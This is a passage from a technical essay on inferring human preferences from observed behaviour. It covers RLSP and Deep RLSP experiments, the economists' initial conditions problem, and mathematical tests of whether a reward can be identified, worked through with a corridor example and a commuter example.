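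The known start is almost as misleading when the model includes the obvious explanation, that she wanted to be in cell 3. Adding a reward for cell 3, with the same prior, gives an estimate of 0.78 for that reward but lowers the carpet weight only from 0.23 to 0.21. Every two-step route from cell 1 to cell 3 crosses the carpet, so liking the carpet and liking the destination both make the trip more likely, and the estimate attributes the trip partly to each.

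The effect is not specific to the way RLSP adds up pasts. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) suggest treating the observed state as something the person chose from all the states she could have left behind. A state's value is the unweighted average reward over all pasts that end there, and the probability that she chose it grows exponentially with that value. In the corridor, this gives a gradient of +7/45 if all pasts start in cell 1 and −2/45 if they can start anywhere. The gradients are smaller, but their sign still depends on the starting state.

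### The gridworld experiments

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in several *gridworlds*, small maps of square cells. Each had a true reward and an incomplete specified reward, such as "go to the purple door" with no mention of vases. RLSP inferred Alice's reward from one observed state, added it to the specified reward, and planned the robot's route using the total. They tuned the balance between the two rewards for RLSP and for the other methods.

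They compared RLSP with three baselines. The first followed only the specified reward, the second penalized any change to the features of the observed state, and the third, *relative reachability*, penalized actions that made other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. In the main comparison, RLSP was given Alice's starting state. The table shows which methods behaved as the true reward required.

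| Environment | Specified reward alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vase and moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to collect, no specified task | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, full task specified | Yes | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Yes |
| Batteries, train left out of the task | No | No | No | Yes |
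| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The penalty for change did worst with the toy train, which moves around its track by itself. The robot immediately broke the train to keep it in place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because a preference about position would not help explain the observed state. RLSP also inferred a task that nobody had specified. A basket that had started empty held two apples in the observed state, so RLSP gave apples in baskets a positive reward, and the robot collected more.

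The batteries are a small example of non-identifiability. One battery is missing and the train is running, which could mean that the person wants a working train, but a dislike of batteries explains the scene almost as well. RLSP assigned some weight to both preferences. The robot still did the right thing, because putting a battery in the train satisfies both, but the experiment does not show what it would do if they called for different actions.

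These are proof-of-concept tests in environments designed to show RLSP's properties, so the successes are little evidence of how often it would work in a real house. The failures are more informative.

### What changes when the start is uncertain

In the first room, RLSP with a known start gave carpets a small positive reward because most routes from Alice's starting point to the door she reached crossed a carpet. Shah and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the few consistent trajectories. With a uniform prior over starting states, many possible routes avoided the carpets, and the carpet weight became slightly negative, the same change of sign as in the smaller corridor example.

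The uniform prior usually weakened correct inferences too. The penalty for broken vases shrank in both rooms, because in many of the newly considered pasts Alice was never near a vase. The reward for apples in the basket fell because one or two of them might have been there from the start. The robot still behaved well in all these cases. However, the penalty for breaking the train grew slightly, perhaps because Alice would have had more chances to step on it if she had started nearby.

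The far-away vase gave the most surprising result. Alice started in the bottom left corner, and no sensible route from there to her goal went near the vase. Given this start, RLSP assigned broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on the way to its own goal. The robot spared the vase when RLSP used a uniform prior over her starting position, because Alice might then have started at the purple door. The shortest route from that door to her goal went through the vase, so its survival would have been evidence that she cared about it.

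Shah and colleagues say that uncertainty improves the result here, because a more diverse set of trajectories prevents overfitting. But the extra evidence comes from pasts that did not happen, and the robot had the correct starting state before a guess replaced it. If the vase had been a cardboard box that Alice was happy to crush, the same reasoning would have led the robot to protect that too. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) later used the same room in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* but took the opposite view, that an algorithm *should* learn nothing significant about the vase because Alice was never close enough to break it.

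I think the later view is better. When the starting state is known, a near-zero weight on vases correctly reflects the lack of evidence about them in Alice's behaviour. The robot's mistake was to treat that lack of evidence as indifference. Her behaviour also gives no evidence about anything she could not have reached from where she began. The carpet case differs because RLSP had a few consistent trajectories there and drew a conclusion from where the carpets happened to lie. A broad prior can help with that problem, but it discards information if the analyst knows the starting state.

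### How long the person has been acting

RLSP also needs a value for $T$, and uses it both for how long Alice has been acting and for how far ahead she planned. It therefore assumes that the robot arrived exactly when her plan ended. The table shows how the corridor gradient, again taken at a carpet weight of zero, changes with the assumed number of steps.

| Assumed number of steps | Start known to be cell 1 | Start could be any cell |
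|---|---|---|
| 1 | No consistent path | −0.22 |
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.10 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.06 |

With one step and a known start, the analyst discovers that something is wrong, since nobody can get from cell 1 to cell 3 in one move. With a uniform prior, the analyst gets no such warning, and the gradient is more than twice as strong as it was for two steps. As the assumed history gets longer, both columns shrink towards zero, because a person who has been wandering for an hour could have come from anywhere, and her position is then little evidence of whether she likes the carpet.

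A vase works the other way, because once broken it stays broken. Suppose an indifferent person stands beside one and chooses at random, at each step, between breaking it and leaving it alone. The vase survives two steps with probability 1/4 and ten steps with probability about 1/1000. An intact vase is therefore stronger evidence that she was taking care when the assumed history is longer.

Shah and colleagues found this difference when they varied $T$ in the gridworlds. They used a uniform prior for these tests, because with a known start RLSP often detected that the start and the observed state were incompatible. The robot did worse when the assumed history was too short, because someone who has taken only one or two actions could have been pursuing many different goals. When the assumed history was too long, RLSP still correctly inferred what the robot should *not* do, but it became worse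 at inferring tasks, because if Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have wanted apples very much.

In the battery environment, inference failed under the assumption that Alice had been there for 100 steps. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, so the observed state would imply that she waited until the 98th step to put one in. Hardly any reward explains this behaviour well.

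In these tests, a robot using a wrong value of $T$ did, at worst, about as badly as one that followed the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues call the decline graceful but warn that this may be specific to their gridworlds. People make long plans with many stages, and a $T$ that covers only the last stage could lead the robot to infer a bad reward, especially if the prior over starting states is uninformative. For instance, if someone is carrying boxes to a van, an analyst who assumes a five-minute history may conclude that she likes vans.

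### From grids to simulated robots

RLSP requires a complete list of states, a known model of what each action does, and features chosen by hand. Without the model, the robot can't tell whether Alice caused what it sees or it would have happened anyway. Even with the model, RLSP can only find preferences that people acted on. Shah and colleagues point out that we want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there, so RLSP would not infer that we want it.

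Lindner and colleagues removed some of these requirements in Deep RLSP, which uses neural networks and runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In a continuous environment, it is impossible to add up all the pasts, so Deep RLSP samples them by working backwards from the observed state. It trains one network to guess which action led to a given state, and another to guess the state before that action. To adjust the weights, it goes through four steps:

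1. Simulate backwards from the observed state for $T$ steps, and add up the features along the way.
2. From each state this reaches, simulate forwards for $T$ steps using the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and add up those features.
3. Subtract the forward total from the backward one, and move the weights in that direction.
4. Retrain the policy and the network that guesses past actions, and repeat.

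The subtraction is the same as in the corridor table, except that it uses samples instead of an exact average. It also omits the correction for luck, which takes a lot of computation and is zero on average. Another network learns the features in advance from random play in the simulator. Lindner and colleagues did not use a neural network for the reward itself, because a single state contains too little information to train one. Such a network could learn to reward only the observed state, which is an extreme form of overfitting.

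Deep RLSP also drops the prior over starting states. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the loss with the example of Alice leaving San Francisco airport. We would guess one flight if we knew she had started in New York, and another if she had started in Tokyo. In return, they no longer need the correct $T$. They begin with $T=1$ and increase it to 10, since short simulations are easier to get right. But a network that guesses previous states learns which ones are common from its training data, so in practice that data acts as an unchosen prior.

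Without information about the start, the algorithm could also settle on the useless explanation that Alice began in the observed state and did nothing. This did not happen in the experiments. Giving more weight to simulated pasts that reached plausible starting states made little difference.

In the gridworlds, with the original hand-made features, Deep RLSP behaved the same way as RLSP. In MuJoCo, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and tried to recover its behaviour from a single state in one of its runs. They compared Deep RLSP with AverageFeatures, a much simpler method that ignores the past and rewards states that resemble the observed one. The scores below are averages over three runs.

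| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopper moves forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simpler method does better on three of the four tasks. One frame of a running cheetah includes the speed of its body and joints, so matching that frame is already a good description of running, and reconstructing the past only adds noise. On the pendulum, Deep RLSP's standard error is 299, nearly as large as its average, so almost the whole score came from one run.

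Simulating the past was more useful for a less obvious skill, in which the cheetah balances on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned this fairly well from one state, while AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. The only evidence is videos, because the numerical measure of similarity that Lindner and colleagues tried was inconclusive. The cheetah also sometimes fell over, which they attribute to the short history. They couldn't lengthen it, because errors in the backward simulation accumulate, and results were worse when they extended $T$ to 30. Deep RLSP also needed the simulator, because when they replaced it with a learned model of the environment, the inferred reward did not work in the real environment.

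### Catching someone partway

Cognitive scientists have studied the same inference in people. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants 23 plans of a room with up to three doors, three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs. Participants were asked which door the person who left the crumbs had used and which goal that person was heading for. Their average answers had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a model that treated every door and goal as equally likely and considered all the paths that could have left the crumbs.

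In some of these rooms, an analyst can infer the goal from the crumbs but not the door, while in others the analyst can infer the door but is left with two possible goals. Uncertainty about the starting state therefore does not always affect the inferred reward. Before worrying about the prior, an analyst can check whether different starting states lead to different rewards, as they did in the corridor, or to the same one.

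Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, developed a faster method that also removes the need to choose $T$. Their person is on the way from an unknown start to an unknown goal $g$, and the observer sees her at one moment, in state $x$. The likelihood of the sighting is

$$\Pr(x\mid g)=\sum_{\tau\ni x}\frac{p_0(s_0)\,\Pr(\tau\mid s_0,g)}{|\tau|},$$

where the sum covers paths $\tau$ of any length that pass through $x$ on the way to $g$, and $|\tau|$ is the length of the path. Dividing by the length allows for the fact that the observer could have looked at any moment. On a long journey, catching her at this exact point is less likely.

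To estimate the sum, they borrow from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera instead of forwards from every lamp. Their algorithm extends paths backwards from $x$ and decides at random after each step whether to stop. It gives more weight to the paths that continue, so that stopping early introduces no bias. With ten samples per goal, it gave results comparable to those that Lopez-Brau and colleagues had needed more than 300,000 samples to get. The estimates also matched the judgements of 200 people well, which is evidence about how people guess at goals but doesn't show that their guesses are right.

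Chandra and colleagues describe RLSP as highly sensitive to $T$, which is a harsher verdict than Shah and colleagues' own. Averaging over lengths is sensible when nobody knows how long the person has been acting, but the result can still depend on where the person started. If the corridor analyst gives one, two and three steps equal prior probability, the gradient is +0.29 when the start is known to be cell 1 and −0.13 under a uniform prior over starting cells, so the signs are still opposite. Chandra and colleagues' method also has a narrower aim than RLSP, because it picks one goal from a short list and doesn't infer weights for things like carpets and vases that the person may care about along the way.

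### The initial conditions problem

Economists face the same difficulty when their records begin after the behaviour did. A woman may enter an employment survey at 35, after years of deciding whether to work. Her first recorded state results from the preferences that the economist wants to infer. James Heckman analysed this *initial conditions problem* in 1981 in *The Incidental Parameters Problem and the Problem of Initial Conditions*.

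Suppose half the people in a survey are keen to work and have a job in any given year with probability 0.9, while the other half have one with probability 0.1. Having a job one year does not affect a person's chance of having one the next. Of the people who have a job in the first recorded year, 90% are keen to work, so 82% of the group have a job in the second year. Among those without a job in the first year, only 18% do. An analyst who allows for both kinds of people, but assumes they are equally common among those with and without a job in the first year, expects 50% of each group to work in the second. The analyst can then explain the gap only by supposing that working one year makes people more likely to work the next, an effect economists call *state dependence*. In fact, the gap comes entirely from lasting differences in how keen people are to work.

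The problem arises only when something unrecorded persists from one period to the next. Rust could safely start from the first recorded mileage of each bus because, in his model, the hidden shocks to Zurcher's decisions were independent from month to month, so the mileage contained everything relevant about the past.

When tastes do persist, a consistent estimate requires "integrating out" all the choice sequences the person might have followed, as Keane and Sauer (2010) put it in *A Computationally Practical Simulation Estimation Algorithm for Dynamic Panel Data Models*. RLSP computes the same sum over pasts. This sum quickly becomes impractical as the number of periods and options grows, so economists have looked for ways around it. Heckman showed that if the process has run unchanged for long enough to settle down, the model itself implies how likely each first state is. That condition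 is often unrealistic, for example for people early in their careers. He preferred to approximate the probability of the first state with a separate equation, although this still left biases of more than 10% in his simulations. Wooldridge (2002) takes the first state as given and models everything after it. Arulampalam and Stewart (2008) compared both approximations with a third and found that none was best in every case. All three usually performed satisfactorily, except when the records covered very few periods.

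Keane and Sauer simulate whole histories from the true start of the process, before anyone has made a choice, and compare them with the recorded part. Exact matches would be very rare, so they assume that people sometimes misreport what they did, which gives every simulated history some chance of producing the record. They applied this method to married women's employment in an American survey covering 1994 to 2003, with no interviews in 1998, 2000 or 2002. A model in which the whole work history matters fitted much better than the popular model in which only the previous period matters, and it implied far less state dependence. Education, young children and the husband's income explained much more than they had before.

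Shoppers present the same problem, since someone who keeps buying one brand may prefer it or may just be used to it. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, infer the unknown initial states together with the preferences, assuming that the market had already settled into equilibrium. They consider this plausible for mature packaged goods. In the published version, they report that popular shortcuts can distort the estimated strength of habit by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. Aguirregabiria, in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed effects unobserved heterogeneity*, studies shoppers who plan ahead, using a fixed-effects model that makes no assumption about how tastes differ between people with different initial states.

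RLSP has a version of this problem that a uniform prior does not solve. Its prior $p_0$ doesn't depend on the reward, so it treats the starting state as independent of Alice's preferences. If she already lived in the house, her preferences had shaped that state too, as had her knowledge at the time if she was still learning how things worked. The gradient should then include another term for how the weights affect the probability of each starting state. Without it, RLSP includes pasts that Alice would never have allowed, such as ones where the train starts with almost no charge. In the battery environment, these pasts led RLSP to assign a near-zero but positive weight to the train losing charge.

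Wooldridge's solution doesn't help a robot that has seen Alice only once, because taking the first record as given leaves no other observations to explain. Heckman's assumption that the process has settled could work in a house where Alice has lived for years, but not in one she moved into last week. The robot can instead place the uniform prior further back in time, so that Alice's own choices have longer to shape the states she passes through, but it then needs a reasonable estimate of how long she has been there.

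## Testing whether the reward can be recovered at all

An analyst can use a short calculation to check whether even unlimited data would be enough to recover a person's reward. The calculation uses only the environment, the discount factor, and the person's assumed starting state and horizon, so the analyst can do it before observing any behaviour. An analyst who is unsure of the starting state can repeat the calculation for each plausible one.

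If a person's routine has no end, her reward cannot be recovered, because her behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. Recovery is more likely if she faces a deadline and her reward stays the same from day to day. As the deadline approaches, she has less future to plan for but the same immediate rewards, so her behaviour begins to separate those rewards from the value she places on the future.

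### What a deadline reveals

Take the two rewards that fitted the commuter's routine equally well, and suppose now that her job is temporary. She knows which day is the last, and nothing counts after it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\lambda=1$, these are the chances that she sets out when she is at home:

| Days left, including today | Happy to set out ($v=0$) | Dislikes the journey ($v(\text{work})=5$) |
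|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 80% | 69% |
| 1 | 80% | 4% |

On the last day there is no tomorrow to travel for, so she chooses by immediate reward alone.

The analyst can work backwards from these percentages. Let $w(\text{home})$ and $w(\text{work})$ be the values of being in each place on the last morning, and let the log-odds of setting out be the logarithm of the chance that the commuter goes divided by the chance that she stays. Her immediate rewards are the same on the last two days, so the log-odds can differ between those days only by $0.9\,[w(\text{work})-w(\text{home})]$. For the commuter who dislikes the journey, the log-odds fall from 0.81 on the first of those days to −3.11 on the second, so being at work is worth 3.92/0.9, or about 4.36, more than being at home. Her last-day choices in each place give the remaining differences, leaving only a constant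 unknown.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the last two days, so a record that stops a week before the deadline is in practice as uninformative as a record of her endless routine.

### Full access and full action-rank

Cao and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test with two conditions. Let $T$ be the number of decisions the person makes.

An environment has *full access* at horizon $T$ if the person could be in any state when she makes her last decision, exactly $T-1$ steps after the start. It isn't enough that she could have visited each state earlier.

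For the other condition, fix a sequence of actions and add up the discounted time she would expect to spend in each state:

$$n(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Each sequence of actions gives a list with one number per state. An environment with $N$ states has *full action-rank* if $N$ of these lists are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others.

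Suppose the commuter starts at home and makes two decisions. If she stays, she spends today and tomorrow at home, and her list, with home first, is (1.9, 0). If she moves, it is (1, 0.9). Neither list is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, as required. She could also be in either place on the last day, so she has full access.

The lists matter because they are the coefficients of the equations that the analyst has to solve. The soft Bellman equation holds for every action, including the ones she rarely takes, so each action gives its own expression for the value of starting at home:

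$$V_0(\text{home})=k_{\text{stay}}+1.9\,w(\text{home}),$$

$$V_0(\text{home})=k_{\text{move}}+1\,w(\text{home})+0.9\,w(\text{work}).$$

The analyst can calculate both $k$s from her choice probabilities and the terminal reward, which she receives for where she ends up after her last decision. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the difference between $w(\text{work})$ and $w(\text{home})$. If both actions had the same list, the unknowns would cancel, leaving nothing to solve.

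Cao and colleagues prove two theorems about a reward that stays the same over time. The environment must have full access from a given start, at horizon $T$ or later, if soft-optimal behaviour observed from that start up to horizon $T$ identifies the reward up to a constant (Theorem 3). Full access and full action-rank at horizon $T$ are together sufficient for an analyst who knows the terminal reward and the soft-optimal policy for each time step to determine the reward up to a constant (Theorem 4). This result assumes that some reward that stays the same over time fits the policy. If the environment has full access but not full action-rank, the reward remains ambiguous.

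The table applies the test to several versions of the commuter's two-day problem. The last column shows how many of her four rewards the analyst could still choose freely. The best possible result is 1, because adding the same constant to all four rewards never changes her behaviour.

| Environment | Start | Lists (home, work) | Full access | Rank | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road open | Home | (1.9, 0), (1, 0.9) | Yes | 2 | 1 |
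| Every action forces a switch | Home | (1, 0.9) | No | 1 | 2 |
| A coin toss decides where she is tomorrow | Home | (1.45, 0.45) | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Road to work closed | Home | (1.9, 0) | No | 1 | 3 |
| Road to work closed | Work | (0, 1.9), (0.9, 1) | Yes | 2 | 1 |

When every action forces a switch between home and work, her only choice might be whether to take the train or the car. The analyst can learn how much she prefers the train, but not whether she would rather be at home or at work, because she never chooses where to be. Observing her for more days doesn't help, since she is always at home on odd days and at work on even ones. The same ambiguity remains when a coin toss determines where she goes, even though she could end up anywhere.

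With the road to work closed, a commuter who starts at home never gets there, so her behaviour gives no evidence about her rewards at work. If she starts at work and can still go home, the same environment passes the test. The result therefore depends on the environment, the starting point and the horizon together, and an analyst who can choose where to begin observing should pick a starting point that passes.

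### What the test takes for granted

The result holds only if the terminal reward is known, an assumption that is easy to overlook. If the terminal reward is unknown, the analyst can add any potential to it and shape the daily reward with the same potential without changing any choice at any horizon. This leaves one number per state undetermined again.

An analyst can recover the wrong reward by treating the end of the records as the end of the task. Suppose the commuter who dislikes the journey has a permanent job, but the records end on a Friday, so the analyst treats Friday as her deadline and sets the terminal reward to zero. She actually carries on the following week, and what comes after Friday is worth 5 more to her if she is at work than if she is at home. Her log-odds never change as Friday approaches, so the analyst concludes that the two places are equally valuable and recovers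 the reward of someone who is happy to set out. The environment passes the test and the reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but it is the wrong reward for predicting what she does if the road closes.

The test also assumes that the analyst knows a separate policy for each day. Cao and colleagues note that learning these policies requires many short trajectories instead of one long one. For the commuter, the analyst would need records of many temporary jobs, all with the same length and the same reward.

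A problem can pass the rank test even when small errors in the data would make the estimated reward useless. Suppose only one in a hundred attempted journeys succeeds during a strike. The commuter's lists become (1.9, 0) and (1.891, 0.009), which are still linearly independent, so the rank is still 2. But the change in log-odds between the last two days is only 0.009 times the difference in value between work and home. If the analyst's estimate of that change is wrong by 0.1, the estimated difference in value is wrong by about 11, compared with about 0.11 when the trains are running. Cao and colleagues warn that estimated policies always contain some error, so in practice the equations often need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution.

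### Reading the answer from a diagram

In many environments, the analyst can tell from a drawing of the environment whether the reward can be recovered. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where the outcome of every action is certain. If the person is soft-optimal and their starting state is known, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Unlimited data therefore determine the total reward of every possible trajectory, up to a constant. The analyst must then work out the rewards of single actions from these totals.

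For the two-day commuter this is easy. The total reward for staying at home twice is double the reward for staying once. Staying and then moving adds the reward for setting out, which can be found by subtracting the reward for staying. The two trajectories that begin with a move each include one of the two rewards at work, which can be found by subtracting the reward for setting out. This ignores discounting, which changes the coefficients but not the conclusion. In larger environments, the trajectories have to be varied enough for the same subtraction to work.

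We can check this by drawing a dot for each state-action pair, and an arrow from one dot to another if the second pair can come immediately after the first. The commuter has four pairs: home/stay, home/move, work/stay and work/move. Home/stay has arrows to itself and to home/move, and home/move has arrows to both work dots. Work/stay has arrows to itself and to work/move, and work/move has arrows to both home dots.

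A starting dot is *$t$-covering* if following exactly $t$ arrows from it can lead to any dot in the diagram. From home/move, one arrow leads only to the work dots, but two can lead to any of the four dots, so home/move is 2-covering.

Kim and colleagues' main theorem applies when every dot can be reached from every other and the data determine the trajectory totals. If some starting dot is $T_0$-covering, then trajectories at least $2T_0$ arrows long determine the reward up to a constant. If no starting dot is covering for any number of steps, no horizon is long enough. The $2T_0$ length is sufficient but not always necessary. For the commuter it is four arrows, or five days, but two days are enough, so the rank test is needed before ruling out a shorter horizon.

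Such a diagram has a covering exactly when it is *aperiodic*, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. An arrow from a dot to itself is a cycle of length 1, so a single action that keeps the person where she is makes the diagram aperiodic. When every action forces a switch, the arrows run only between home dots and work dots. Every cycle then has an even length, so the diagram has no covering.

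The reward can be recovered even if the commuter never stays anywhere for two days running. Suppose that from home she can go either straight to work or to a training centre first, and that work always leads back home. Her cycles have lengths 2 and 3, which have no common factor. A corollary of Cao and colleagues guarantees that seven decisions are enough, and a direct calculation with a discount factor of 0.9 shows that four are enough in this case.

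A computer can find the common factor of all the cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows. If some dots are impossible to return to, a covering is still sufficient, but Kim and colleagues do not determine what condition is necessary.

They suggest using the theorem to design experiments. For example, a neuroscientist who wants to know how mice value cheese, traps and the scent of females should build a maze in which the mouse can stay still. This is sensible, but the theorem also assumes that the mouse plans for a known horizon. A mouse that doesn't know when the trial will end doesn't change its behaviour as the end approaches, and the commuter's table shows how much of the evidence comes from that change.

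When outcomes are uncertain, a person's behaviour may no longer reflect the total reward of each trajectory. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment in which the next state is completely random whatever the person does. Even if one state were worth 10 more than the rest, she would still choose every action equally often, as the commuter does when a coin toss decides where she goes. Cao and colleagues extend their guarantees to environments with milder randomness, provided that in every state the person has at least as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as there are possible next states. The commuter's case meets this condition even if trains fail one morning in ten, because staying and setting out still give her two linearly independent sets of probabilities over two places.

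### One matrix for any environment

Listing action sequences soon becomes impractical. With four actions and 15 decisions, the rank test involves more than 268 million sequences. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent test that works whether or not outcomes are certain, and the computation it requires grows only polynomially.

It starts from the same equation as before, written once for each action in each state that the person could be in at time $t$:

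$$r(s,a)-V_t(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')=\lambda\log\pi_t(a\mid s).$$

The rewards and values on the left-hand side of the equations are unknown, and their coefficients form a matrix that doesn't depend on the person's behaviour. The analyst finds all the changes to these unknowns that leave every left-hand side the same, then looks only at how those changes affect the rewards. If all they can do is add the same constant to every reward, the reward is recoverable up to that constant.

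For the two-day commuter, the last-day equations require both rewards at home to change by the same amount, $x$, and both rewards at work to change by the same amount, $y$. The last-day values of being at home and at work also change by $x$ and $y$. On the first day, the value of staying at home changes by $x+0.9x$ and the value of setting out changes by $x+0.9y$. Both must equal the change in the value of starting at home, so $x=y$ and the rewards are determined except for an added constant.

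Shehab and colleagues tried the test on a grid of 25 cells with four directions of movement. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved at random to a neighbouring cell or stayed where it was. With 15 decisions, the matrix has at most 1,500 rows and 475 columns. The open grid passed the test from every starting cell. It failed when the agent could no longer stay in the same cell, for the same reason that the forced switch failed. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so at any given time it can only be on cells of one colour.

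The grid also failed when a wall forced an agent starting in the bottom left corner to travel up the left edge. The agent passes through those cells whatever it does and never returns, so the analyst can raise or lower the rewards there without changing any of the agent's choices.

### How known features help

A setting that fails the test can pass if we know what the reward depends on. Shehab and colleagues placed a burger joint and a charging station in the grid with the wall, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to the two. This left only two unknown weights, and all four placements they tried passed the test. The agent's choices elsewhere in the grid reveal the weights, which determine the rewards along the wall.

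In the matrix test, the analyst keeps only the undetermined changes that some combination of features could produce. In three of the four placements there were none, so the data determined even the constant. In the fourth, the constant remained undetermined, as it does whenever the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then add up to the same number in every cell.

Features don't help if behaviour carries no information about how the agent values them. When every action forces a switch, for example, adding a feature for being at work doesn't help the analyst recover the reward. Features can also produce false confidence, because the test assumes they cover everything the agent cares about. If the agent also likes the view from the left edge and no feature represents it, the analyst will still get a unique answer, but it will leave the view out.

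### When no constant reward fits

The sufficient condition in Theorem 4 applies only if some reward that stays constant over time fits the behaviour. Over two days, the commuter's behaviour can't contradict this assumption. Her policy consists of three percentages, one for home on the first day and one for each place on the last, and the three differences between her four rewards can be chosen to match them. A third day makes the assumption testable. The log-odds of setting out from home and the log-odds of staying at work must then change by the same amount between the last two days, since both depend on the same difference in value. If they don't, her reward changed or she isn't soft-optimal.

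Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a method that an analyst who suspects the reward changed can use to look for when. It searches for a reward that fits the policy with as few changes as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, finds the longest stretch that one constant reward can explain, then begins a new stretch with a new reward. They prove that no other reward that fits the policy has fewer changes. The number of changes found is a lower bound on how often the person's reward really changed, because a constant reward can sometimes produce the same policy as a changing one. In the two-day problem, for instance, the algorithm would never find a change.

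### Rewards in places the person never goes

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a general version of the closed-road result that also covers continuous states and actions. They fix the starting distribution and the transitions, and let the reward vary between time steps. Two rewards then produce the same distribution of trajectories if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and any changes to rewards that the soft-optimal person has no chance of collecting.

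A soft-optimal person gives every action some probability, so the only states she has no chance of visiting are those she cannot reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these states are the same for every reward, so the analyst can identify them in advance without knowing hers. Real datasets also miss some states that she can reach. If one trajectory in 10,000 reaches a certain state, a set of 1,000 trajectories has about a 90% chance of missing it.

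For rewards built from features, they also give a test that doesn't require knowing the weights. For each action, the analyst calculates how much more of each feature the person can expect from then on than she would get on average from that state. The analyst then multiplies these amounts together for each pair of features, averages the products over her behaviour, adds them up over time and divides by $\lambda$. The resulting matrix measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The data can't determine any combination of weights that the matrix sends to zero, and these combinations are the same whatever weights the analyst uses for the calculation.

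Suppose the commuter's reward has one weight for each day at work and another for each journey. The simplest choice is to set both weights to zero, so that she picks each action half the time. Over two undiscounted days starting at home, with $\lambda=1$, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix sends no nonzero combination of weights to zero, so enough two-day records would determine both weights. When every action forces a switch, she makes the same number of journeys and spends the same number of days at work whatever she chooses. Every entry in the matrix is then zero, and her record would be the same whether she loved the journey or hated it.

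## Narrowing the set with assumptions and new observations

When behaviour alone leaves the reward undetermined, an analyst can assume more about the reward or watch the person in new circumstances. For the commuter with the endless routine, the only unknown is $d$, how much better off she is at work than at home. She sets out on 80% of mornings and stays at work on 90% of days, which fits every value of $d$. A prior over rewards would favour some values without adding evidence about her.

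### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists call the action whose reward they fix in advance an *anchor action*. *Deep PQR* (2020) argues that firms have natural anchors, because not selling a good or not entering a market typically earns nothing. The known reward doesn't have to be zero, and it can vary from state to state. When modelling Harold Zurcher's decisions, Kang uses engine replacement as the anchor and treats the cost of a new engine as known.

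The anchor supplies the value function that behaviour leaves open. Write $a_s$ for the anchor action in state $s$ and $g(s)$ for its known reward. The choice rule says that $Q(s,a_s)=V(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$, and the soft Bellman equation gives a second expression for the same $Q$. Setting them equal gives

$$V(s)=g(s)-\lambda\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

Only $V$ is unknown, and there is one equation per state. Repeatedly updating any initial guess converges to the single solution, as with the soft Bellman equation. The analyst then substitutes $V$ into the formula for the feasible set to calculate every other reward. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that this always works.

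Assuming rewards for staying put is convenient in the commuter example because staying leads back to the same state, so each equation can be solved separately. If the reward for staying at home is 0, then $V(\text{home})=-\log 0.2/(1-0.9)=16.1$. The table shows the results of three assumptions about the reward for staying at work.

| Assumed reward for staying at home | Assumed reward for staying at work | Inferred $d$ | Forecast: tries to set out if the road closes |
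|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −15.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 81% |
| 0 | 2 | 5.0 | 4% |

Setting both anchors to zero gives the strangest answer, even though it looks like the most neutral choice. The reward for setting out becomes +14.9 and the reward for leaving work becomes −15.7, which describes someone who loves the journey to work, hates the journey home and gets nothing from staying in either place.

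All three rows reproduce her routine exactly. The feasible set contains exactly one reward for each pair of anchor values, so the fit is perfect whether the anchors are right or wrong. But moving the anchor at work by half a unit changes the forecast for the closure from 81% to 4%. The effect is so large because she can stay indefinitely, and at a discount factor of 0.9 an endless run of stays counts ten times as much as a single stay.

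Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction, because an anchored model can still represent any policy. Kang is right about fitting the old behaviour, but Rawat and Rust's warning about wrong anchors matters more for transfer. With $n$ states, one of the $n$ anchor values only sets the zero point of the scale, while the other $n-1$ are assumptions about how the person's rewards compare across states, which can't be tested with the old data.

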